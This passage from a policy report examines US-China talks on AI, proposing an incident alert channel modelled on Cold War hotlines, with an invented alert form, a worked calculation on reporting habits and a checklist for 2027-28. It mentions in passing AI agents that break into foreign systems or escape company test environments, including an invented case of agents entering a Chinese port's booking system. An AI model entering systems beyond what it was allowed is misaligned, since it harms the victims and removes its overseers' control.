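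Officials could avoid both problems by requiring alerts only for a short list of targets, such as government networks, power grids, banks and hospitals, and letting each side report anything else if it wished. Systems connected with nuclear command belong at the top of the list. Al-Sayed warns that an AI agent's intrusion could reach nuclear command networks that are entangled with other networks, and that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the US might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks.

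One practical way to settle who defines a serious threat is to let the sender decide what to report and give the other side the right to ask about anything it finds. The United States and Russia did something similar in 2013. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, they discussed cyber threats for two years before agreeing to use the links between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for questions about cyber incidents. These offices were set up in 1987 to exchange arms control notices. Security Magazine reported that either country could ask about an incident that seemed to come from the other's territory, or give notice of a cyber exercise that might look like an attack.

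The right to ask is especially important for AI because the country responsible may not know that anything has happened. OpenAI found the Australian break-in almost two months late, and no government could have sent an alert before then.

### Who may send an alert

The 1963 line between Moscow and Washington connected the two leaders. The risk reduction centres work at a lower level, with staff on duty around the clock at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow, according to the 2013 joint statement in the American Presidency Project's archive. An AI channel should resemble the centres, because a report that software has entered a hospital's computers needs to arrive quickly and shouldn't require a president's approval.

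Beijing would find it difficult to use an incident channel quickly. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that Chinese officials below the top have little authority to talk to a foreign government in a crisis and risk accusations of foreign influence if they do. Nobody communicates until the leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. The leaders could avoid that delay by authorising one office in advance to send a standard form. Wang notes that China has not named a body to run the channel. Bessent leads on the American side, but the Treasury could leave overnight staffing to the State Department's existing centre.

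Information about most incidents will start with companies, which is the main difference from the nuclear case. A government knows about its own missiles but may know nothing about an AI agent in a company's test environment. Al-Sayed points out that some recent incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves, and that American companies share models with the government voluntarily. She concludes that a channel modelled on the risk reduction centres is "pointless" without regulation that makes companies accountable.

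A channel could still be useful for voluntary reports and for answering questions, but Washington can't promise to report most accidents if it doesn't hear about them. In a related point about AI in general, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

Companies could also send alerts themselves. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told Chinese state television that a practical "red telephone" for AI had been discussed, though he didn't say that companies should use it. A direct message from the developer would be faster and more detailed than one relayed by two governments. But a Chinese ministry would not know whether the company was speaking for Washington, or what its lawyers had removed from the message. It would be sensible for the company to contact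 the victim about repairs while its government sends the formal alert.

### What an alert should contain

The risk reduction centres use short messages in a fixed format. Al-Sayed thinks such a format could be useful in itself, because governments would have to work out technical and organisational questions to fill it in. A fixed format also reduces translation problems, since the two sides can agree on both language versions before an emergency.

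The table shows what an alert might look like. In this invented case, an American company's test agents have entered a Chinese port's booking system.

| Item | Invented entry | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, in universal time | First access 02:10 on 4 March, discovered 19:30 on 5 March | Investigators can match it with their own records without confusing the dates in two time zones |
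| System affected | Booking system of a port operator in Ningbo | Officials know whom to call |
| How to recognise the activity | Four network addresses | They can check part of the claim themselves |
| Present state | Company stopped the agents at 20:05 | They know whether to expect more |
| Cause | Unknown, accident suspected | They don't mistake a first guess for a finding |
| Next message | Within 12 hours | They don't read anything into silence before then |

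The form leaves out the model's name and how it got in. The port's engineers would want the method so they could fix the vulnerability, and the company could give it to them privately. The entry on the cause should allow "unknown", because a sender who must name a cause will either wait too long or guess, and a wrong guess would make the next explanation harder to believe.

### Whether an alert is free of blame

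Before the Beijing summit in May, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI suggested a no-blame hotline on which either side could flag suspected AI-driven incidents, as Chen reported. The hotline would be no-blame because people report more of their mistakes when doing so does not lead straight to punishment. Both governments have already used technical findings against each other's AI products. If Beijing spent a week publicizing the first American alert on television, Washington might not send another.

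Ng's proposal does not give the details. "No blame" could mean that an alert does not count as an admission of legal fault, and that the receiving government will not publish it or cite it as grounds for sanctions. The promise would have to end if the sender had lied.

Al-Sayed argues that when governments handle incidents between themselves, they can obscure failures that are the developer's responsibility, which is a reason not to make a broad promise of protection. A Chinese hospital that lost a week of work to an American agent would also have a fair claim to compensation. The two governments can meet this objection by limiting the protection to themselves. Washington would face no retaliation for sending the alert, but the company would still answer to regulators and courts. The company might then be slower to tell Washington, so each country would need its own penalty for late reporting.

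### How the other side confirms receipt

The United States and China already have several crisis lines. They announced a link between their presidents in 1998, agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Freeman and McFarland found that Beijing has rarely used such links during a crisis.

After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In 2022, during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the American defence secretary and the top American general could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the defence secretary's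 call on the defence line. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The Moscow line was more successful, partly because of its design. Although it was nicknamed the "red telephone", it was a text link, which gave each side time to read a message carefully before replying. Each government wrote in its own language, so neither had to trust its translators to phrase a warning in a foreign one. Operators also sent test messages every hour, so they would notice a fault even when there was no crisis.

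Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by the risk expert Christian Ruhl for a text line between Washington and Beijing that would let a duty officer acknowledge a message without formally replying. This suits the Chinese system because the officer would confirm only that the alert had arrived, without commenting on its content. For AI alerts, the first acknowledgement could be automatic, with a second sent once a person has read the message. The channel would also need the agreed way of confirming messages that Kahl, the former Pentagon official, proposed.

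### What happens after an alert

The first duty under the 1971 agreement fell on the side that had the accident, which had to make every effort to make the weapon harmless. The equivalent for AI is to stop the agents, keep the records of what they did and send an update at the promised time. These duties would be a small burden compared with the risk of a misunderstanding, although a company might have to shut down an expensive experiment before it knew exactly which agents were responsible.

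The receiving side's duties are harder to define, because no government will promise to hold back while its power grid is failing. But it could promise to acknowledge the alert, check the information in it and ask questions through the channel before publicly accusing the sender. Even a modest rule like this would help, since LaRoche's second complaint, as EconoTimes reports it, is that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an incident.

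The two countries agreed to something similar in their 2015 cyber agreement. It set up twice-yearly meetings to review the "timeliness and quality" of each side's responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. It also provided for a hotline in case a request ran into difficulty, according to the text reproduced in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015). The AI dialogue could hold similar reviews, with specialists at each session going through the alerts since the last one and comparing how long each side took to answer.

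### How much an alert tells the other side

A simple calculation shows why habits matter so much. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose China has found an intrusion by an American AI system and thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States did it on purpose. In 100 cases like this one, the intrusion would be deliberate in 20 and accidental in 80.

Now suppose that the United States reports 80% of its accidents and falsely reports 20% of its deliberate intrusions as accidents. Of the 80 accidents, it reports 64 and stays silent about 16. Of the 20 deliberate intrusions, it reports 4 as accidents and stays silent about 16.

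China therefore receives 68 alerts, 4 of them sent to cover up a deliberate intrusion. When China receives an alert, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is 4/68, or about 6%. China receives no alert in the other 32 cases, 16 of which were deliberate, so the chance there is 16/32, or 50%.

The result is very different if the United States hardly uses the channel. Suppose it reports only 10% of the 80 accidents and passes off 5% of the 20 deliberate intrusions as accidents. It then reports 8 accidents, sends a false report about 1 intrusion, and stays silent about the other 72 accidents and 19 intrusions.

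| | Channel in regular use | Channel rarely used |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 100 cases | 68 | 9 |
| Chance of a deliberate act after an alert | 4 of 68, about 6% | 1 of 9, about 11% |
| Chance of a deliberate act after silence | 16 of 32, or 50% | 19 of 91, about 21% |

If the channel is rarely used, silence raises China's suspicion only from 20% to 21%, because silence normally follows an accident. An alert would still be reassuring, but China would receive one in only 9 cases out of 100. Regular use makes the channel informative and also makes silence alarming. Once China expects a message after every accident, not receiving one more than doubles its suspicion.

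If American officials build up a good record and a company then takes two months to notice that its AI agents have escaped, Beijing may take the delay as a sign of guilt. The officials can reduce that risk by answering questions promptly, even if the honest answer is that they have found nothing so far and are still looking. The same would apply to Chinese officials if a Chinese agent entered an American system.

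The calculation assumes that China knows how often the United States reports accidents and how often it lies. A real government would have to learn this from experience, and serious incidents may be too rare for it to learn much. Minor alerts and joint drills would give it more experience, but they can't show how honest the other side would be about a serious incident. The figures above support Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), who argue in the title of their Institute for Security and Technology article, *Before the first AI crisis*, that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" first.

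### Secrets, cover stories and unanswered messages

Security officials in both countries will worry that an alert could reveal what their AI can do. If an agent has broken into a well-defended bank, for example, reporting it shows the rival that such an agent exists. If the victim has already found the intrusion, the alert reveals little beyond which country was responsible. It reveals more if the victim hasn't, which is one reason to leave out the method, as the form above does. Neither government would report that an intelligence agency's secret hacking agent had gone out of control, so the channel will work better for company accidents than for state ones.

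A second worry is that an attacker could steal data and then use the channel to report the theft as a malfunction. In the invented example, if the United States passed off 80% of its deliberate intrusions as accidents, the same rate at which it reports real ones, China would receive 64 honest alerts and 16 false ones. The chance that an intrusion reported as an accident was deliberate would be 16 out of 80, or 20%. The alerts would be worthless because this is the same as China's estimate before receiving one.

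The best protection against a false alert is to ask for details that the receiver can check. A false alert that lists network addresses helps the victim find the intruder, which hurts the attacker if the operation is still going on. An attacker who has finished has less to lose, so China should treat an alert as evidence and keep investigating, for example by checking whether the agent went for the files a spy would want. Questions sent through the channel reveal what the victim has noticed, so a government that suspects a deliberate operation may prefer to watch quietly for a while.

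Past calls have gone unanswered, so there is good reason to fear that Beijing would ignore the channel. Freeman and McFarland report a common Chinese view that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders" and make the United States more willing to take risks near China. Officials in Beijing could make the same complaint about AI, saying that American companies will run more dangerous tests if they can simply send an alert when an agent escapes. A duty to stop the agents and explain the remedy would partly answer that complaint.

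An encouraging precedent dates from the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election. General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart on the defence line and succeeded in reassuring him. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because an American attack seemed imminent. A government that has just found foreign software in its power grid would have a similar reason to want an explanation.

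An AI alert also needs less from the other side than those calls did. Clinton needed Jiang to answer the phone. A written alert can achieve much of its purpose once an investigator in Beijing has read it, compared the addresses with the victim's records and seen that the activity has stopped, even if no Chinese official replies.

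## Judging what regular meetings produce

A working incident channel would be a substantial result for two governments that have held only two confirmed formal sessions on AI in three years. Most meetings produce less, and officials tend to call any result progress. To judge the next readout, legislators and journalists need to know which results are hard to achieve and what evidence would show that the two sides have achieved them.

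### Seven products, from easiest to hardest

1. **Shared vocabulary.** Both governments publish the same definition of a term such as "incident", in English and Chinese. Glossaries by outside experts don't count until officials adopt them.
2. **Knowledge of the other side's thinking.** Outsiders can rarely see this. The best public sign is a proposal that one side changes between meetings to meet the other's objection.
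3. **A leaders' statement.** Both governments publish the same commitment. One side's account of a private conversation isn't enough.
4. **Parallel measures.** Both countries take similar steps, and officials confirm that they compared notes first. Without that confirmation, the similarity may be a coincidence.
5. **Notice of incidents.** One government tells the other about a real event before the press reports it. Confirmed test messages between named offices would be a good start.
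6. **Agreed rules.** The two sides sign a text that specifies what each must do, and they meet to review whether they did it.
7. **Verified limits.** Each side gives up something it wants, and the other can check.

The list is ordered by how much each product requires of a government. The first three require little more than time and words, while the last two create duties, and the other side can complain if they aren't met. One honest warning at the right moment could still be more useful than a verified limit on the wrong thing, so the order doesn't rank importance. Governments can also produce these out of sequence. For example, two presidents can issue a statement that requires nothing of either of them while their officials are still arguing over definitions.

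### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some captains maneuvered dangerously. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The United States proposed talks the next year, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two sides signed an agreement in May 1972.

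The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. It did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. Naval officers from the two countries met once a year to review the incidents since their last meeting.

By the usual estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave much of the credit to the agreement's modest aims and to the navies' habit of handling complaints themselves, without publicity.

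Détente, the general improvement in relations in the 1970s, does not easily explain the decline, because it was over by 1980 and incidents stayed well below their old level. The growth of the Soviet navy is harder to rule out. The navy had more valuable ships to lose each year, so it had its own reasons to discipline reckless captains. The agreement probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

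The annual reviews also survived most of the period's quarrels, including those over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. But the Soviets put off the 1985 meeting after the Pentagon cut back the social events around it to protest the killing of an American officer in East Germany.

The agreement could not settle a legal dispute. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

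### The US-China maritime consultations

In January 1998 the United States and China signed an agreement to hold regular consultations on military safety at sea. It copied the annual meetings of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement but not its rules, so the officers had no agreed standard for reviewing an incident. American officers wanted to talk about safe distances, while Chinese officers objected to American surveillance flights and voyages near China's coast, which Washington considers lawful.

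Three years later, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The two militaries did not agree on detailed rules for encounters until 2014.

Even then, the results were poor. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing blames the American flights. China had also cancelled the consultations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

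American commanders reported a sharp fall in risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The consultations resumed only in April 2024, so they can't have started the fall. An order from the top is a better explanation. The consultations may have helped officers get to know each other, but the fall in intercepts is little evidence that they did anything more.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

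In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary spying.

The following June, the American security firm FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The number of break-ins per month had fallen from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in the spring of 2016.

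However, the promise can't have caused most of the fall, because the fall began in mid-2014. FireEye pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. Washington was also preparing sanctions on Chinese companies just before the summit. If the threat of sanctions changed Beijing's mind, the agreement mostly put in writing a decision Beijing had already made.

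Measurement is also a problem because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. Hackers who got better at hiding would appear to have stopped. A rival firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempts on American technology and drug companies within weeks of the promise. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, accused China of breaking the agreement but also said that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015.

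Ministers held three review meetings in the agreement's first 15 months. In 2017, the Trump administration replaced these with a new dialogue, which met once.

### What separated the useful talks from the idle ones

A narrow scope mattered more than having professionals run the talks. Naval officers ran both sets of maritime talks, but the case that talks changed behaviour is good only for the American-Soviet ones. In the 1972 talks both sides accepted collisions as the subject, whereas in the later talks the Chinese side wanted to discuss whether American ships and aircraft should be in the area at all. The 2015 promise was also narrow and left out most spying by design.

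The American-Soviet reviews had some protection from political quarrels because few people outside the two navies paid attention to them. China cancelled the maritime consultations in 2022 to send a public message about Taiwan, which would not have worked with a meeting the public had never heard of. However, legislators can't easily judge talks that benefit from being obscure.

Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and the 2015 case fits this one poorly. Intrusions fell even though politicians ran the process and a new administration soon dropped it. The threat of sanctions may have mattered more there than the design of the meetings.

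The AI dialogue now has the weaker version of each feature. Economic ministers lead it, its published subject is "risks and benefits", and its last session was held as part of a trade negotiation.

### The AI talks from November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | What happened | Type | Months since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks | Announcement | – |
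| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Formal session | 6 |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use in Lima | Leaders' statement | 6 |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to launch a dialogue | Announcement | 18 |
| September 2026 | Officials meet in New York; the governments then announce a standing dialogue and an incident channel | Formal session, two mechanisms | 4 |
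| November 2026 | Bessent describes an understanding on military AI after Shenzhen | Statement by one side | 2 |

The two governments have held two formal sessions in 36 months, 28 months apart. They have produced one confirmed leaders' statement and announced two mechanisms. By comparison, American and Chinese ministers met three times in the 15 months after the 2015 promise.

The talks have also tended to start late. The New York session came 18 weeks after the May summit, while Bessent had expected a gap of four to eight weeks.

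The marks below apply the evidence set out at the start of this section.

| Product | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Absent | The governments use different names for the technology, and neither has defined an "incident" |
| Knowledge of the other side's thinking | Achieved in part | Washington's alert proposal changed within a week into wording that both sides published |
| Leaders' statement | Achieved | Both governments published the Lima commitment, though only Washington has described one from Shenzhen |
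| Parallel measures | Absent | No official is known to have credited a new step at home to the talks |
| Notice of incidents | Announced only | Neither government has confirmed a message, a test or a responsible office |
| Agreed rules | Absent | No text sets out duties for either side |
| Verified limits | Absent | Neither government is known to have proposed any |

The second mark is the most debatable, since officials may have changed the wording simply to get a text finished before the presidents met.

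The third mark depends on what counts as a product of the talks. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the outcomes up to early 2025 "modest" and consider the nuclear commitment the most significant advance. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It is uncertain whether the Geneva talks contributed to that commitment. If it is excluded, three years of official talks have produced some mutual understanding and an announced channel.

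Camp and Bachman also gave the new administration a list of options. Trump has since taken up one, a leaders' summit that included AI. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the important issues that got only a "light touch" in Beijing. Another option, a separate official dialogue on military AI, hasn't happened. Camp and Bachman also wanted more technical experts in unofficial talks, with a key role for national laboratories, including their own.

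There were reasons in September to expect more. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The first chance to confirm this was in November, but neither government has published a record of a session that month.

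A person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists possible questions. The two sides would first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. This last point goes well beyond anything Bessent has described in public, because it would make reporting mandatory instead of voluntary.

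### The case against talking, and the replies

The debate in Washington doesn't follow party lines. Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner" and did not see a path to useful talks. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details first. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them because he thought the two leading countries needed to discuss the "parameters" of an international agreement. Some former American officials are also sceptical. The Carnegie Endowment favours talks but considers the scepticism "appropriate" after Geneva.

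**China could gain information.** This is part of Blumenthal's worry about intellectual property. A Chinese delegation could learn from the Americans' questions which dangers the Americans have found in their own models, and it could learn more from a demonstration of a test.

Some former officials make the reverse argument. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu calls talking to Chinese officials a form of "self-preservation" because it gives Washington "visibility" into where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She asks whether Americans really want to give up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

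Chu's argument should go over well in Congress but would go over badly in Beijing, where officials could quote it as proof that the talks are an intelligence operation. A better reason to meet is to learn how the other side would interpret a strange intrusion, because both sides can benefit from that, whereas they can't both win a contest to learn each other's weaknesses.

It is also unclear how much Washington has learned. The Americans who say talks provide insight have not given a public example from Geneva or New York. They may have good reasons for keeping examples secret, but a legislator could ask for one in a closed briefing.

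**The talks have not yet won China relief from export controls.** Stanciuc reports that chip controls were not part of the New York discussion of AI, and in November the Commerce Department tightened them. Washington had already approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies before the May summit, when no AI dialogue existed. Beijing then held up the purchases, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists. AsiaOne reported that in November Bessent was still describing a "paucity" of Chinese orders.

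Beijing may also want relief from chip controls less than it did. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes their absence from the May summit partly to China's drive to make its own chips. But the same ministers handle trade and AI, and a president who wants a tariff deal could still offer chips as part of it. Congress should watch for new chip licences shortly after an AI session, though the trade talks alone could explain them.

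**Talks could give false comfort.** The 2015 promise is the best example. Washington shelved its sanctions, and FireEye's figures made the problem look almost solved. But in 2018 the US Trade Representative's office concluded that commercial hacking from China had continued. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI if they put off safety rules or fixing vulnerable software because a dialogue exists.

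Supporters can reply that neither country is relying on the talks in that way. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, expects Beijing to pursue guardrails while also deploying AI agents faster. But this only means the talks aren't slowing anything down. Reporting what the talks have not achieved as plainly as what they have is the better protection against false comfort.

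Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, is sceptical of Chinese commitments in general. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) accuses China of industrial espionage and intellectual property theft, and wants Washington to hold it to account for promises it doesn't keep. His list of outcomes from the May summit, drawn from both governments' accounts, doesn't include the AI talks. Talks that only exchange views produce few promises to break, so his criticism will matter more if the two sides agree on rules.

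China has repeatedly broken off dialogues, including the maritime consultations and the arms control talks it suspended in 2024. American administrations have also abandoned dialogues, as they did after Geneva and with the cyber reviews of 2017.

Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks that regular negotiation may not create trust but can stop either side from arbitrarily wrecking a truce. She was writing about the new trade and investment boards. Past interruptions suggest that she is too optimistic. A broken dialogue still does little harm if no urgent procedure depends on it, so the incident channel should work whether or not the next meeting takes place.

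The case for holding talks is stronger than the case against, mainly because the talks so far have had almost no downsides. The objections get stronger as the talks get more ambitious. A joint test would reveal more than an exchange of definitions, and a government is more likely to relax because of an agreed rule than because of a polite readout.

### Chinese objections and the countries outside the room

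Chinese officials accuse Washington of using AI security to justify holding back Chinese technology, according to Modern Diplomacy's *AI Rivalry and Distrust Limit Expectations for Trump Xi Summit*. For example, Lee writes that officials at first treated the abilities of the Mythos model as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later worried that American companies could keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Mythos therefore prompted both suspicion of American motives and interest in talks.

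Beijing can test its suspicion by looking at what the Americans ask for. Alerts and shared testing methods would not slow Chinese companies down, but limits on open-weight models would, as would some of the measures against copying that Washington wants to discuss. An American delegation that spends most of a session on open-weight limits and copying will confirm Beijing's suspicion, whatever its intentions.

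Governments outside the talks have a different complaint, that two powers are discussing risks that affect everyone. When asked in September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, the Chinese foreign ministry pointed to the UN, Xinhua reports. 玉渊谭天 also wants the talks to let more countries be heard, but the September texts provide no way to do that.

The Australian break-in and the reported ARTEX attack on the European Commission support the complaint, because neither Australia nor the European Union would receive an alert through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

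A bigger meeting would be slower, however, and the Trump administration opposes global rules. The 1972 agreement suggests a compromise, since Britain signed its own version with the Soviet Union in 1986 and several other NATO countries did the same over the next few years. Similarly, if the United States and China agreed on an alert form and published it, other governments could adopt it without attending the talks.

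Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that progress at the federal level might be slow and that California could go first in building trust and a framework. Many of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so its officials and Chinese regulators could usefully compare their safety laws. But California officials could not promise alerts on behalf of the United States, because the US Constitution reserves treaties and most foreign policy to the federal government.

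### A checklist for 2027 and 2028

The checks below need only public information. They fall six, twelve and twenty-four months after December 2026.

| By | Question | Where to look | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Have the two sides held another formal session? | Readouts from both governments | Both give the same date; a remark between presidents doesn't count |
| June 2027 | Who receives an alert? | Official statements, congressional hearings | Each side names an office |
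| June 2027 | What is an "incident"? | Texts in both languages | A shared definition or list of examples |
| December 2027 | Have specialists met without their ministers? | Readouts, agency calendars, conference remarks | At least one confirmed meeting |
| December 2027 | Has anyone used or tested the channel? | Official statements, company disclosures | Both sides confirm a test or a real message |
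| December 2027 | Does China confirm the Shenzhen understanding? | Chinese foreign and defence ministry statements | A published sentence that matches an American one |
| December 2028 | Has either country changed its rules after comparing notes? | New regulations and the officials who explain them | Similar steps in both countries, with credit to the talks |
| December 2028 | Do the two sides review past alerts? | Readouts | A regular review, even if the contents stay secret |
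| December 2028 | Have the talks survived a serious quarrel? | Dates of sessions before and after it | The next session took place roughly on time |

The June 2027 checks are deliberately easy to pass. If the answer to all three is no, the September agreement has fared no better than the November 2023 agreement, which led to a single meeting.

The question about rules could be answered sooner if officials take up Gilad Abiri's proposal. In November, he argued in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be a parallel measure, since each country could write its own requirements.

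The dialogue may face a trade dispute early. In September the presidents extended the tariff truce by only two months, to about 10 January 2027, unless they agree on a longer extension in Miami. If the truce lapses and the AI session still goes ahead, the dialogue has some protection from such disputes.

The political calendar could distort the later checks. China's Communist Party is due to hold a congress in autumn 2027, and officials may avoid new commitments in the months before. By December 2028 the United States will have elected a new president, who takes office the following month. The Geneva talks did not continue after the last change of administration, so a journalist should ask whether the departing officials have prepared a handover and whether the new team intends to hold the next meeting as scheduled.

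Some useful results will stay secret, as the 1972 reviews mostly did. Legislators can still learn something by asking questions that officials can answer in public without revealing what anyone said. They could ask when the last test message was sent, how many alerts have been sent and received, what hours someone is on duty and how many engineers attended the last session. An official who refuses to answer any of these questions probably has little to report.

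A real incident is the best test of what the meetings produce. When a company next discloses that its AI agents have entered a system in the other country, reporters should ask for the dates when the company told its own government, when that government told the other one, and when the other government replied.
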